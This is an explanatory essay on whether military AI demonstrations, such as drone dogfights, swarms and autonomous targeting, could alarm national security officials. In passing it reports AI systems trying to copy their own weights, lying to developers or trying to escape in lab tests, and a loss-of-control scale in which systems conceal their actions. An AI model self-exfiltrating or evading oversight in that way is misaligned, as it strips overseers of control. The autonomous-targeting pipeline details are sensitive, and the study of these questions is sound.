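# Military AI demonstrations as warning shots for national security audiences

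## What is a warning shot, and who is the national security audience?

A warning shot is an event that makes an audience take a danger seriously while there is still time to act. The phrase comes from soldiers and sailors, who fire wide of a target to make it stop before they fire at it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it means an incident or demonstration that reveals how dangerous the technology could become but does little enough harm that governments can still respond. Examples could include an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a city's electricity for a day, or a military system that performs far better than rival armed forces thought possible.

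Armed forces already rely on AI. An estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which has been in development since 2017 and combines sensor data to speed up target selection. Ukraine and Russia both mass-produce ground combat robots. These changes have mostly been gradual, and few people outside defence circles have seen any of them as a warning. Whether a more striking demonstration could alarm the people who handle national security depends on what counts as a warning shot and which of those people see it.

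### Competing definitions

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an introductory guide to AI risk, traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It notes that some people use the term for any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others use it only if the event also has disastrous consequences, such as mass death. If operators catch an AI system trying to break out of its safeguards before it does harm, the episode is a warning shot only under the broader definition.

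The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people worry about the next one. It calls any event that raises concern, catastrophic or not, a "warning sign". A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that creates common knowledge, so that everyone recognises the danger and knows that everyone else does too. By these definitions, a weapons test that hurts nobody is at most a warning sign. A test that a government shows only to people with security clearances could hardly be a fire alarm, because nobody else learns of it. In practice, writers often use the three terms interchangeably. The *Newsletter archive* of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists an August 2026 issue titled "The most urgent warning shot yet", whose first item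 is a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI.

Other definitions measure the event's effect on people. Under one that has circulated on AI safety forums since 2020, the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, mainly government officials and AI researchers, who previously doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI. Under a 2024 version, it must leave more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. The difference matters for defence because an official who became convinced of the danger, and concluded that the country must therefore develop the technology before its rivals, would count towards the 2020 threshold but not the 2024 one.

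Critics of the 2020 definition objected that almost nothing could meet it. They thought COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics. The definition's proposer agreed that events that convinced fewer people, say one sceptic in ten, were also worth considering, and came to think that a series of smaller incidents could have the same effect as a single shock. There is some evidence that sceptics are hard to persuade. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock took part in a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage.

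A more basic complaint is that the idea is circular. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot is not a disaster, so observers have to infer the danger, and they are free to infer the opposite. The essay's main case is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Some people saw an early sign of hostile AI, but others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and users were soon sharing Sydney's threats as jokes. People similarly disagree about whether the near misses of the Cold War prove that the world was lucky or that deterrence holds. On this argument, a promise to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot is empty, because the person making it can always decide that an event was not a warning shot.

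This criticism is fair when people wait for a warning shot without saying what one would look like. It is weaker when they set a threshold beforehand, because a survey could at least show whether half of a named group had changed their minds. The criticism is still correct that no demonstration is alarming in itself, since the same footage can alarm one audience but not another. Any useful account therefore has to specify the audience.

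### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

The most detailed list of conditions dates from 2026 and comes from writers who want the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, halted at once. They believe that anyone who builds an AI more intelligent than all humans, with today's understanding of the technology, will get everyone killed. They wanted to know whether some lesser event could bring about a halt in time. To do so, they argue, an event must be:

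1. Likely: it is plausible, given what people now know, that the event will happen at all.
2. Timely: it comes before the chance of an effective preventive response has gone.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on the people who see it or hear of it.
4. Sudden: the event or its effects unfold quickly enough for people to experience a distinct moment.
5. Unexpected: it lies well outside what the audience thought plausible, so that they cannot dismiss it as luck or a one-off.
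6. Attributed to AI: the audience believes that AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
7. Productive of backlash: it turns people against further AI development and does not make them keen for more.
8. Matched by an available response: a worked-out and legitimate policy already exists, with well-placed people ready to argue for it.

It may be impossible to check the second criterion while it still matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which developments would make it hard or impossible for governments to restrain AI later, including the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett thinks researchers understand AI development too poorly to say when the point of no return will come. A demonstration that looks like an early warning could therefore come too late. Barnett recommends that governments take cheap steps now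 to keep their options open.

The fourth criterion guards against gradual normalisation, in which people lose their sense of alarm when a large change arrives in small steps. Forum writers call this "frog boiling". It is especially likely with military technology, because armed forces tend to introduce new systems in stages over many years.

The eighth concerns politics more than the event itself. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States responded in part by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to and the attacks gave them an occasion. The supplement suggests that politicians who were prepared could use a minor AI disaster in much the same way to ban superintelligence. But a shock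 gives power to whoever has a plan ready, and a defence ministry's plan may well be a procurement programme.

The same writers got mixed results when they applied their list to military AI. Command-and-control software such as Maven does badly on suddenness, because it has improved over years and largely out of public view. It does worse on backlash, because the officers who use it see large gains and no clear downside. Footage of armed robots is visceral, but viewers may blame the manufacturer or the police force that deployed them and overlook the AI. Software that made existing drones far better might strike specialists as a step change (a jump in capability outside the expected trend), but a government that saw it might simply want the software for itself.

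That last difficulty shows that the list contains a value judgement. Backlash here means hostility to further AI development, not limits on how armed forces may use a weapon. Someone who wants AI halted has good reason to make backlash a condition of success, but someone who thinks the proper answer to a rival's new weapon is a better defence does not, and would say the warning had worked once legislators voted to fund that defence. It is clearer to define a warning shot by the alarm it causes and to treat what governments then do separately.

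### Why officials are a separate audience

The national security audience consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence analysts, legislators and advisers who judge threats and set defence policy. They can react to an event that the public never notices, partly because the full extent of military AI use is classified and only people with clearances may learn of a remarkable test. Their work also helps them recognise what a test implies. A trial in which one drone defeats ten changes nothing in most people's lives, but an officer responsible for protecting an air base can see at once what it would mean there.

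National security officials may also be unmoved by events that alarm AI researchers. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant suggested that a good warning shot would be a model caught copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, out of the company's control. Another replied that this frightens people who already believe that a model that can copy itself can multiply and then become hard to switch off. Officials who don't hold this theory might hear only that something odd happened and that the company caught it and fixed it. The second participant named three developments more likely to move the US government: an AI that can devise new weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted hacking that reaches critical infrastructure or impresses the intelligence agencies, and a sudden increase in the military capabilities of AI.

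This was an informed guess by a writer who admitted to still working out how the national security community thinks. Later events fit it reasonably well. When Anthropic reported that its model Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights in an artificial test, one participant in the same discussion complained that nobody seemed to care, although another attributed the indifference to the contrived set-up. But in 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos scared policymakers. This supports the item about hacking, but the one about military capability remains untested.

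The reply also conceded that a leap in a rival's military power is frightening for reasons that have little to do with misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Alarmed officials may focus on matching the rival and pay no more attention than before to whether anyone can control the technology.

Another participant described how officials might become alarmed without a dramatic event. US intelligence agencies might name three events in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary they prepare for the president, as signs that some danger is approaching. Six months later, they might report in the brief, based on secret sources, that two of the three have happened. Officials take such a report seriously, though the public may never hear of it. Anyone who wants a particular sign to count would have to persuade government analysts beforehand that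 it is relevant.

This is in tension with the requirement that a warning shot be unexpected, because the officials in the example knew exactly what to look for. Both can hold if the timing is the surprise, as when an event that analysts had placed years away happens this spring. Naming the signs in advance also partly answers the charge of circularity, since it commits the audience to them before anyone knows the result.

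The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has tried to build such a scheme for loss of control, when human operators can no longer stop a model from going beyond its limits. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven M. Kelly describe how they borrowed "Indications and Warning", a method familiar to intelligence officers, and set five levels of severity. The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation. At level 3, several signals may be converging, but operators can intervene. At level 4, operators start to lose that ability, and the system may be actively concealing what it does. Because the scheme tracks the conduct of AI models, a comparable scale for military capability would need its own indicators, such as the number of defended targets that a given force of drones can reach.

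### Four forms of demonstration

A demonstration is any event that shows others what a military system can do. *Credibility Controversies* (Montgomery, 2021), written just after the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, starts by distinguishing a state's reputation for resolve from its reputation for strength. Governments that worry about their credibility usually make statements, reassure allies, sell arms or send ships to a trouble spot. These measures address doubts about resolve. To address doubts about strength, governments have to provide evidence of what their forces can do, and Montgomery distinguishes four ways to provide it.

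Operations use forces for real in circumstances relevant to the commitment in doubt. Exercises simulate operations. Experiments demonstrate emerging technology or a new use of existing technology. In an exhibition, a government deliberately releases information about a new or sensitive system.

Forms of demonstration differ in how much they reveal about AI. A drone on a parade truck looks the same whatever software it carries, so an exhibition may reveal almost nothing about that software. An experiment can isolate the software's effect by flying the same aircraft with the old program and with the new one. Exercises and operations add crews, weather and an opponent, so their results are more relevant to war, but it is harder to tell how much the AI contributed.

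The audience varies too. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a study of how China signals deterrence, mentions parades and press coverage alongside demonstrations for defence attachés, the officers whom states post to their embassies abroad. Demonstrations for attachés show a capability only to the national security audience. A state that stages one hopes to alarm its rival enough to deter it. If the demonstration also turns anyone against military AI, the state will usually not have intended that.

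### Indifference, investment and restraint

An audience can respond to a demonstration in three broad ways, and the first is to do very little. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the world's reaction to AI systems that lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug". Officials may likewise treat a weapons test as normal progress that they had expected and planned for.

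Alarm can also produce an investment response, in which a government funds, builds or fields more of the technology or of defences against it, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a formal model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. In the model, a limited disaster does not slow the race unless it changes the players' payoffs, and it speeds the race up if the players believe their own payoff exceeds their rival's. A disaster slows the race only if it is severe enough to make governments impose new rules, such as liability for the harm that AI causes. This result is deduced from assumptions about how competitors reason, and the model covers companies and states pursuing general AI. The stakes may be different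 in an arms race in drones.

Many defence analysts would consider investment the sensible outcome. Montgomery urges the United States to build military power against China and to show it, arguing that visible strength deters attack and reassures allies. Advocates of a halt see the same spending as the failure they most fear, because it adds to the pressure on every other state to move faster.

The remaining possibility is restraint, which can mean a rule on how forces use a weapon, a ban on a class of weapons, or limits on AI development itself. Only limits on AI development would count as acting on a backlash, as advocates of a halt define it. A government could promise that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, keep that promise, and still buy AI for the rest of its forces.

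## What would a striking military AI demonstration show, and how close have tests come?

A demonstration is most likely to alarm officials if it shows a large military gain that they can trace to AI. One good candidate, according to the paper that proposed the eight criteria, is a software upgrade that makes existing drones far better at fighting. There is no public record of such an upgrade, but armed forces, companies and universities have tested several of the capabilities involved, including AI pilots, self-flying racing drones, swarms, and weapons that choose their own targets.

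### How software could transform existing drones

The scenario's proponents expect AI to surpass people at writing software before it does at designing hardware, so they expect the first military surprises to come from new code. A developer would ask an advanced model to write flight and combat software for a drone already in service. The drone's computer would be far too small to run the advanced model, but it could run the specialised program the model wrote. The drone might also exchange messages with the model whenever it had a radio link.

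This order seems reasonable because a model can test a program in simulation thousands of times a day, whereas a new aircraft has to be built and flown. But AI is speeding up hardware design too. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions a battery-powered drone that the US Army designed from computer prompts in under ten minutes and built within 24 hours. In the summer of 2026, it flew for more than eight hours, beating the previous endurance record by 50 minutes. If airframes and software improve together, observers will find it harder to tell which produced a striking result.

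The proponents suggest three results that specialists would notice:

- In a dogfight between autonomous drones, one upgraded drone beats ten that run the previous best software.
- An upgraded drone easily beats the best human pilots, even when they greatly outnumber it.
- Upgraded drones evade the best defences against drones.

The dogfight would give the clearest evidence about software, because all 11 aircraft could be identical. A win over human pilots would be more ambiguous, because people fly small drones by watching video over a radio link, and the delay puts them at a disadvantage however skilled they are. Success at evading defences would depend heavily on which defences the organisers chose.

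Even the dogfight would need careful design. Many small attack drones destroy a target by crashing into it, and a drone that does this cannot defeat nine more. The upgraded drone would need a reusable weapon, such as a gun or a net launcher, or the organisers would have to score simulated shots.

They would also have to decide what counts as the previous best software. A country can test a new program against its own older ones, but its rivals keep theirs secret. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that governments can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but have no obvious way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting. A country could therefore win a genuine ten-to-one victory over its own old software and still not know how it would fare against an enemy.

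### What "one beats ten" would require

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out equations that relate the size of a force to the quality it needs. Suppose that n upgraded drones fight m older ones. Let α be the rate at which one upgraded drone destroys older drones, and β the rate at which one older drone destroys upgraded drones. If every drone can aim at any opponent throughout the fight, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still firing:

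dm/dt = −αn and dn/dt = −βm

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αn² − βm² stays constant during the fight, which is Lanchester's square law. The two sides are evenly matched when αn² = βm², so with n = 1 and m = 10, α must be 100 times β. The advantage has to be so large because the ten drones fire ten times as many shots and their opponent has to destroy ten targets instead of one.

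A drone that destroyed opponents at ten times the normal rate and was ten times as hard to destroy would have a hundredfold advantage, because the ratio of α to β would be 100.

The square law assumes that every drone can find and reach every opponent, that survivors switch at once to a new target, and that the rates never change. Lanchester's linear law describes a fight in which opponents meet in successive duels while the rest wait. Losses then occur in a fixed ratio, and the sides are evenly matched when αn = βm, so the single drone needs to be only ten times as effective. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit.

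Software could influence which law applies. A drone that used speed or buildings to face its ten opponents one at a time would need a tenfold advantage instead of a hundredfold one. Good swarm software on the other side would have the opposite effect by helping all ten attack together.

Both laws describe average losses in large forces, but a single drone either survives or doesn't. If each kill is a matter of chance and r is the ratio of α to β, the probability that the single drone destroys all ten is the product of r/(r + k) for every k from 1 to 10 when they attack together. In successive duels, it is (r/(r + 1))¹⁰. These formulas give the following results:

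| | All ten attack together | Ten successive duels |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage needed for parity under Lanchester's laws | 100 times | 10 times |
| Chance that the single drone wins with that advantage | 59% | 39% |
| Advantage needed to win nine contests out of ten | About 520 times | About 95 times |

The bottom row matters most for a demonstration because officials could dismiss one victory as luck. To win reliably, the upgraded drone would need an advantage several times larger than the parity figures suggest.

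### AI pilots in fighter aircraft

The best-known early contest took place in simulation. In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US defence department, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 at close range with guns only.

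The simulation gave the AI exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors cannot provide. The program also favoured head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Five fights are also too few to show how large its advantage was. An AI that won 75% of its duels would still sweep a five-fight series about a quarter of the time.

DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not need to take over during the dogfights. The flights were a substantial advance on the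 simulator because the software had to cope with real aerodynamics and obey safety rules. But officials did not say who won, so outsiders cannot estimate from the trials how much better or worse the AI was than a human pilot.

More recent trials have used uncrewed aircraft. The Aviationist's *BQM-177A, Airbus DT25 Target Drones Test Flown with Hivemind AI* (2025) describes flights of Hivemind, an AI pilot made by the US company Shield AI, on two jet drones that armed forces normally use as targets. Engineers fitted Hivemind to the Airbus DT25 within three months. In Norway, the drone tracked a live aircraft playing the enemy, in normal and degraded conditions. According to Naval Aviation News (2025), the version on the US Navy's BQM-177A can plan routes and manoeuvre without remote input, and the Navy planned a further event where operators would direct several autonomous systems at once.

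These flights support one part of the scenario, since new software gave old aircraft new abilities. They provide less evidence about combat, because tracking an aircraft is only an early stage of defeating it, and neither report describes a fight against another AI pilot or against superior numbers.

### Racing drones against human champions

Drone racing provides a longer series of direct comparisons. Pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates using video from an onboard camera, so people and machines can compete on the same course. The machines were far behind in 2019, when an autonomous drone from MAVLab, a team at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, took 11 seconds to complete a course that a human pilot flew in six (Fortune, 2019).

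By 2022, a drone called Swift could compete with champions. Researchers in Switzerland trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error against a numerical score. According to The Debrief, Swift practised for the equivalent of a month in simulation, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. It then raced three human champions on a track the researchers had built in a hangar near Zurich. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, a result published in *Nature* and reported in Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023). This was a first for AI in a physical sport, but the margin was modest and the researchers had prepared the software for that setting.

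Conditions were harder at a championship in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* describes irregular lighting, widely spaced gates, few visual markers and a type of camera that distorts images at speed. Drones still exceeded 150 km/h. MAVLab's entry flew two laps of the 170-metre course in 17 seconds, averaging about 72 km/h, and beat three champion pilots in head-to-head races, as Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reported. Tom's Hardware highlighted the drone's neural network, which sent commands directly to the motors. Conventional designs put a separate, human-designed controller between the two.

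Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, called the AI drone's win an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that defeated a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. They complained that the win had attracted little attention in the US military and national security community.

The comparison with Go looks weaker after the following season. In January 2026, the human champion Minchan Kim won a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi against an AI drone from the racing team of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a local research organisation. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), which TII itself published, says that few people in the arena had expected a human win. The score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the last race, according to Fast Company Middle East. The autonomous drones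 at the event had only one forward-facing colour camera and a motion sensor. TII's drone had set the fastest lap in the separate speed trials, at 12.032 seconds, as tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reported.

The best human and AI racers are therefore closely matched, at least when the AI has such limited sensors. That is remarkable progress since 2019, but it is a long way from one machine beating ten people. Racing also leaves out much of what makes combat difficult. The gates don't move, the pilots know the course in advance, and nobody shoots at the drones or jams their signals. The fixed course favours the AI, which could practise it endlessly, but the lack of jamming may hide one of the AI's advantages, because an onboard program doesn't need a radio link.

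### Swarms and the number of drones per operator

Recent swarm tests have mainly checked whether several drones can work together under the control of a few people. In December 2025, the software company Auterion flew ten drones from three manufacturers as one group in Munich for government customers. DroneXL (2025) reported that eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft found and struck targets together, although human operators guided them. The main advance was that each drone could work with models it had never flown alongside.

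The following month, US troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding in Florida, with one drone leading the others to their targets. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials called it the first such swarm strike on American soil. Auterion (2026) also announced a live-fire test at Camp Blanding that month, in which one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets. The company said a single soldier could now deliver the combat power of an entire formation. A test with three drones and three targets is limited support for such a large claim, and neither account mentions any defenders.

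In terms of Lanchester's equations, such tests show that a given number of soldiers can use more drones, but not that each drone fights better. An army might care more about using more drones, particularly if it has plenty of them and too few trained pilots. But a demonstration of this would differ from the one in the scenario, in which the smaller force wins.

In a June 2026 trial on more difficult ground, Australian, British and US soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain in England, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The trial was part of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* adds that intelligence from a British swarm passed immediately through a British server to American and Australian ones, and that the trial also examined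 how to keep people in control. Neither account gives a success rate or compares the software with an older version.

Some defences have been tested too. The US company Fortem said its autonomous interceptors stopped several drones at once in a test, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*. This matters for the third proposed sign, because an upgraded drone would have to get past defences that are also becoming more autonomous. A drone that evaded only older defences might not impress officers who have newer ones.

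Human pilots can also produce lopsided results. During Aurora 26, an exercise in Sweden in May 2026, Ukrainian drone pilots played the opposing force on the island of Gotland. One of them tracked down a modern Leopard 2 tank almost as soon as it began to advance. Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* credits people who had recently been fighting at the front, so the result reflects experience and tactics more than AI. If an AI-controlled force did equally well in a similar exercise, officials would need to know how well skilled human pilots had done with the same drones before attributing the result to software.

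### Machines that find their own targets

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The aircraft came from BAE Systems and the software from Scaleout, a Swedish company. The strike received wider attention only in September, when TechRadar reported it. InternetUA, which retold that report, notes that a person started the mission, people set its limits, and a pilot stood by on a continuous radio link but did not intervene. According to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the software also used a map that people had drawn.

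Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a system works. It describes a winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden, but with a different aircraft and different targets, so it may concern another flight. The drone carried out five steps:

1. A small vision model examined each camera image for military vehicles.
2. The software estimated how far away each vehicle was. A camera makes distant objects look smaller in a predictable way, so the distance is the camera's focal length multiplied by the vehicle's true height, divided by its height in the image. The software then averaged many estimates and gave more weight to confident detections.
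3. A scoring formula ranked the targets.
4. If the drone lost sight of its chosen target, it flew to the last known position and kept looking.
5. When the target reappeared, the drone steered towards it and corrected its course 30 to 50 times a second.

All this ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer small enough to fit inside the drone. Scaleout reports a delay of about 30 milliseconds between an image and a detection. Flying at about 20 metres per second, the drone would travel about 60 centimetres in that time. The estimated positions were within one or two metres of the true ones, despite fog and temperatures of −18°C.

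This is good evidence for the part of the scenario in which existing drones run specialised software on small onboard computers. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Russia has already used a module from the same Jetson Orin family in an experimental attack drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

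The Swedish strike is less impressive as a sign of superiority. The engineers decided in advance which vehicles the drone could recognise and how to rank them, and the target did not defend itself. Because there was a standby link, the January flight also did not test what would happen if an enemy cut communications, although the software could work without them. Earlier weapons could already choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the 1990s, can search for radar transmitters and attack them without knowing their locations at launch. The Swedish software extends this ability to vehicles that emit no signal, which it has to recognise by camera.

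The US start-up Scout AI has used much larger models. At a closed test in central California, someone typed a command into its Fury Orchestrator system. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. TechSpot reported that no human intervened between the command and the explosion.

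Scout AI's system could interpret a general instruction and divide up the work, whereas the vision model on the Swedish drone had only about three million parameters and did one job. But the truck was an easy target, and a conventional guided weapon could also have destroyed it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports military experiments with such models but warns that their reliability is hard to verify. Scout AI expected to need at least another year before the system was ready for use.

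Autonomous ground vehicles have had to solve the more basic problem of crossing rough country. DARPA's RACER programme developed software for this, and in October 2025 US Army engineers used one of its heavy vehicles to practise clearing a path through a minefield at Fort Hood in Texas. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes the programme near its end. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* reports that the designers assumed satellite navigation might fail, so the vehicles relied less on it and on routes planned in advance. RACER is therefore one of the few public tests designed around a condition that forces would expect in war.

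A year later, in mid-October 2026, DARPA had four ground robots search for enemy forces as a team at Fort Knox in Kentucky. The robots detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, but a human operator had to approve every engagement. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported that European allies had asked for the exercise. It tested teamwork and movement more than fighting ability. Because a person approved each attack, it could not show whether the robots would have chosen the right targets alone.

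### Can AI write better drone software than people?

As of early December 2026, no public test appears to have shown AI-written flight or swarm software beating the best human-written software. Armed forces or companies may have run such a test in secret. The published research is mostly on easier questions.

AI can write working drone software. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI model wrote every line of a command-and-control system that ran on a real drone and handled mapping, mission planning and safety rules. Development was orders of magnitude faster than for comparable systems written by human programmers, although it was limited by how much code the model could consider at once. The gain was in programming speed rather than combat performance, but it could matter a great deal to an army that needs to update its drones every week.

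Two other projects had models write the software that controls a machine's movement. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a program for a simulated landing task, using reports on why earlier versions had failed. The best version succeeded 70% of the time. An engineer could read and change every rule in it, which is an advantage over a neural network but does not make up for the failure rate. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026) has a language model write a program that sets every weight in a neural network, which then controls drones serving as airborne communications stations. This is close to the scenario's central mechanism, in which a large model produces a small controller, but the drones do not fight.

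Large models can also command drones directly. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), models from five providers each had to take off, choose a random compass direction, move one metre that way and land. All five succeeded on two types of aircraft, within four attempts each, and a sixth model succeeded on one type at the fifth attempt. The flights took place in a cage with satellite guidance, and the autopilot flew the aircraft.

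Racing drones such as Swift are a borderline case. Their networks learned to fly in simulation rather than from hand-written rules, but human engineers designed the simulation, the scoring and the training method. In the scenario, an advanced model would do the engineers' work much better. Viewers could not tell from footage of the drone whether engineers or a model had done this work, so a government that wanted to prove it was a model would have to reveal how it had made the software.

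The defence company Anduril runs a competition, the AI Grand Prix, that comes close to the right format. All teams must use identical drones and cannot change the hardware (Defence Connect, *Anduril makes global challenge with fully autonomous drone racing tournament*). Entrants submit only an algorithm (Semafor, *Anduril launches new drone racing competition*, 2026), and the winner can receive $500,000 and a job. Around 3,000 teams took part in virtual qualifying (Troha, *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, 2026), and the organisers scheduled the final for Ohio in November 2026.

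To test the scenario, the organisers would need an entry that an AI model had written without human help, and would need to replace the race with a fight in which drones could jam or shoot one another. They could then raise the number of opponents from one to ten and see how many it took before the AI-written software began to lose.

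## What makes officials see a step change rather than normal progress?

Officials judge a new capability against what they expected to see by that date. If analysts had expected a rival's drone to beat three opponents and it beat ten, they would have reason to suspect a step change. If they had expected eight, they would probably call the result normal progress, although the drone would be just as dangerous. Two officials with different forecasts can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test, even if both reason well.

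### How far one event should change an official's mind

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has made a leap in drone software. The rival then stages an impressive display. The official estimates that such a display is 80% likely if the leap is real and 40% likely if it isn't, because a government can also rehearse a good show with ordinary drones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

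P(leap | display) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Now suppose that the official learns of a battlefield result instead. A real leap would produce such a result 50% of the time, but ordinary progress would do so only 2% of the time:

P(leap | battlefield result) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 74%

The battlefield result is much more persuasive than the display, even though a real leap is less likely to produce it. How likely a leap is to produce the evidence matters less than how that likelihood compares with the likelihood under ordinary progress. The battlefield result is 25 times as likely under a leap, while the display is only twice as likely. Evidence is strong when ordinary progress would almost never have led to it.

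The official's starting point also makes a large difference:

| Belief in a leap beforehand | After the display | After the battlefield result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 74% |
| 30% | 46% | 91% |

An official who began at 1% would still think a leap unlikely after the battlefield result. Five displays with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32 if they were independent, enough to outweigh the battlefield result. Displays by the same government are rarely independent, because a rival that faked or rehearsed one probably did the same with the others.

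The example assumes that a leap either happened or did not. But many military technologies improve a little every few months, and in those cases no single event is much more likely with a leap than without one. An official can follow every improvement closely, revise their estimates sensibly each time, and never have a reason for alarm, even though the total change over ten years is enormous.

### Project Maven and gradual normalisation

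Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, is probably the best-documented case of military AI gradually becoming normal. It began with a demo for Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. The US military was recording more drone video than its analysts could watch, and Work asked for the demo after Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to process the video. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demo was rudimentary, but it impressed Work, who approved the project in April 2017, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

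The early software gave officers little reason to think that warfare had changed. By the end of 2017, the team had deployed algorithms in Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. A contractor later helped the troops get some value from the software. During one raid, human screeners missed a person hiding in bushes, but an algorithm detected the person. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

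Maven then grew in stages. By 2018, it had reached more than 60 sites, and its algorithms were analysing text, photographs and security cameras as well as drone video. Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. In 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for choosing targets, and the project started training models on satellite images.

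Use grew just as steadily. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of the programme, counted 20,000 active users in May 2025. The estimate of 80,000 comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It rests on Palantir's claim that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years, and nobody has published a count to confirm it. If the claim is right, the user base quadrupled in a year, but anyone who knew the trend would have expected that.

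An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision, which finds objects in images, had made targeting ten times faster and that large language models had added a fivefold gain, according to CSIS. These figures are uncertain because they come from a single source, whose agency produced some of the models. If the two gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, or about 54% faster each year if the improvement was spread evenly over the nine years from 2017 to 2026. The total change would astonish an officer who had seen only the first and last versions, though one who had used every version would remember it as a series of useful updates.

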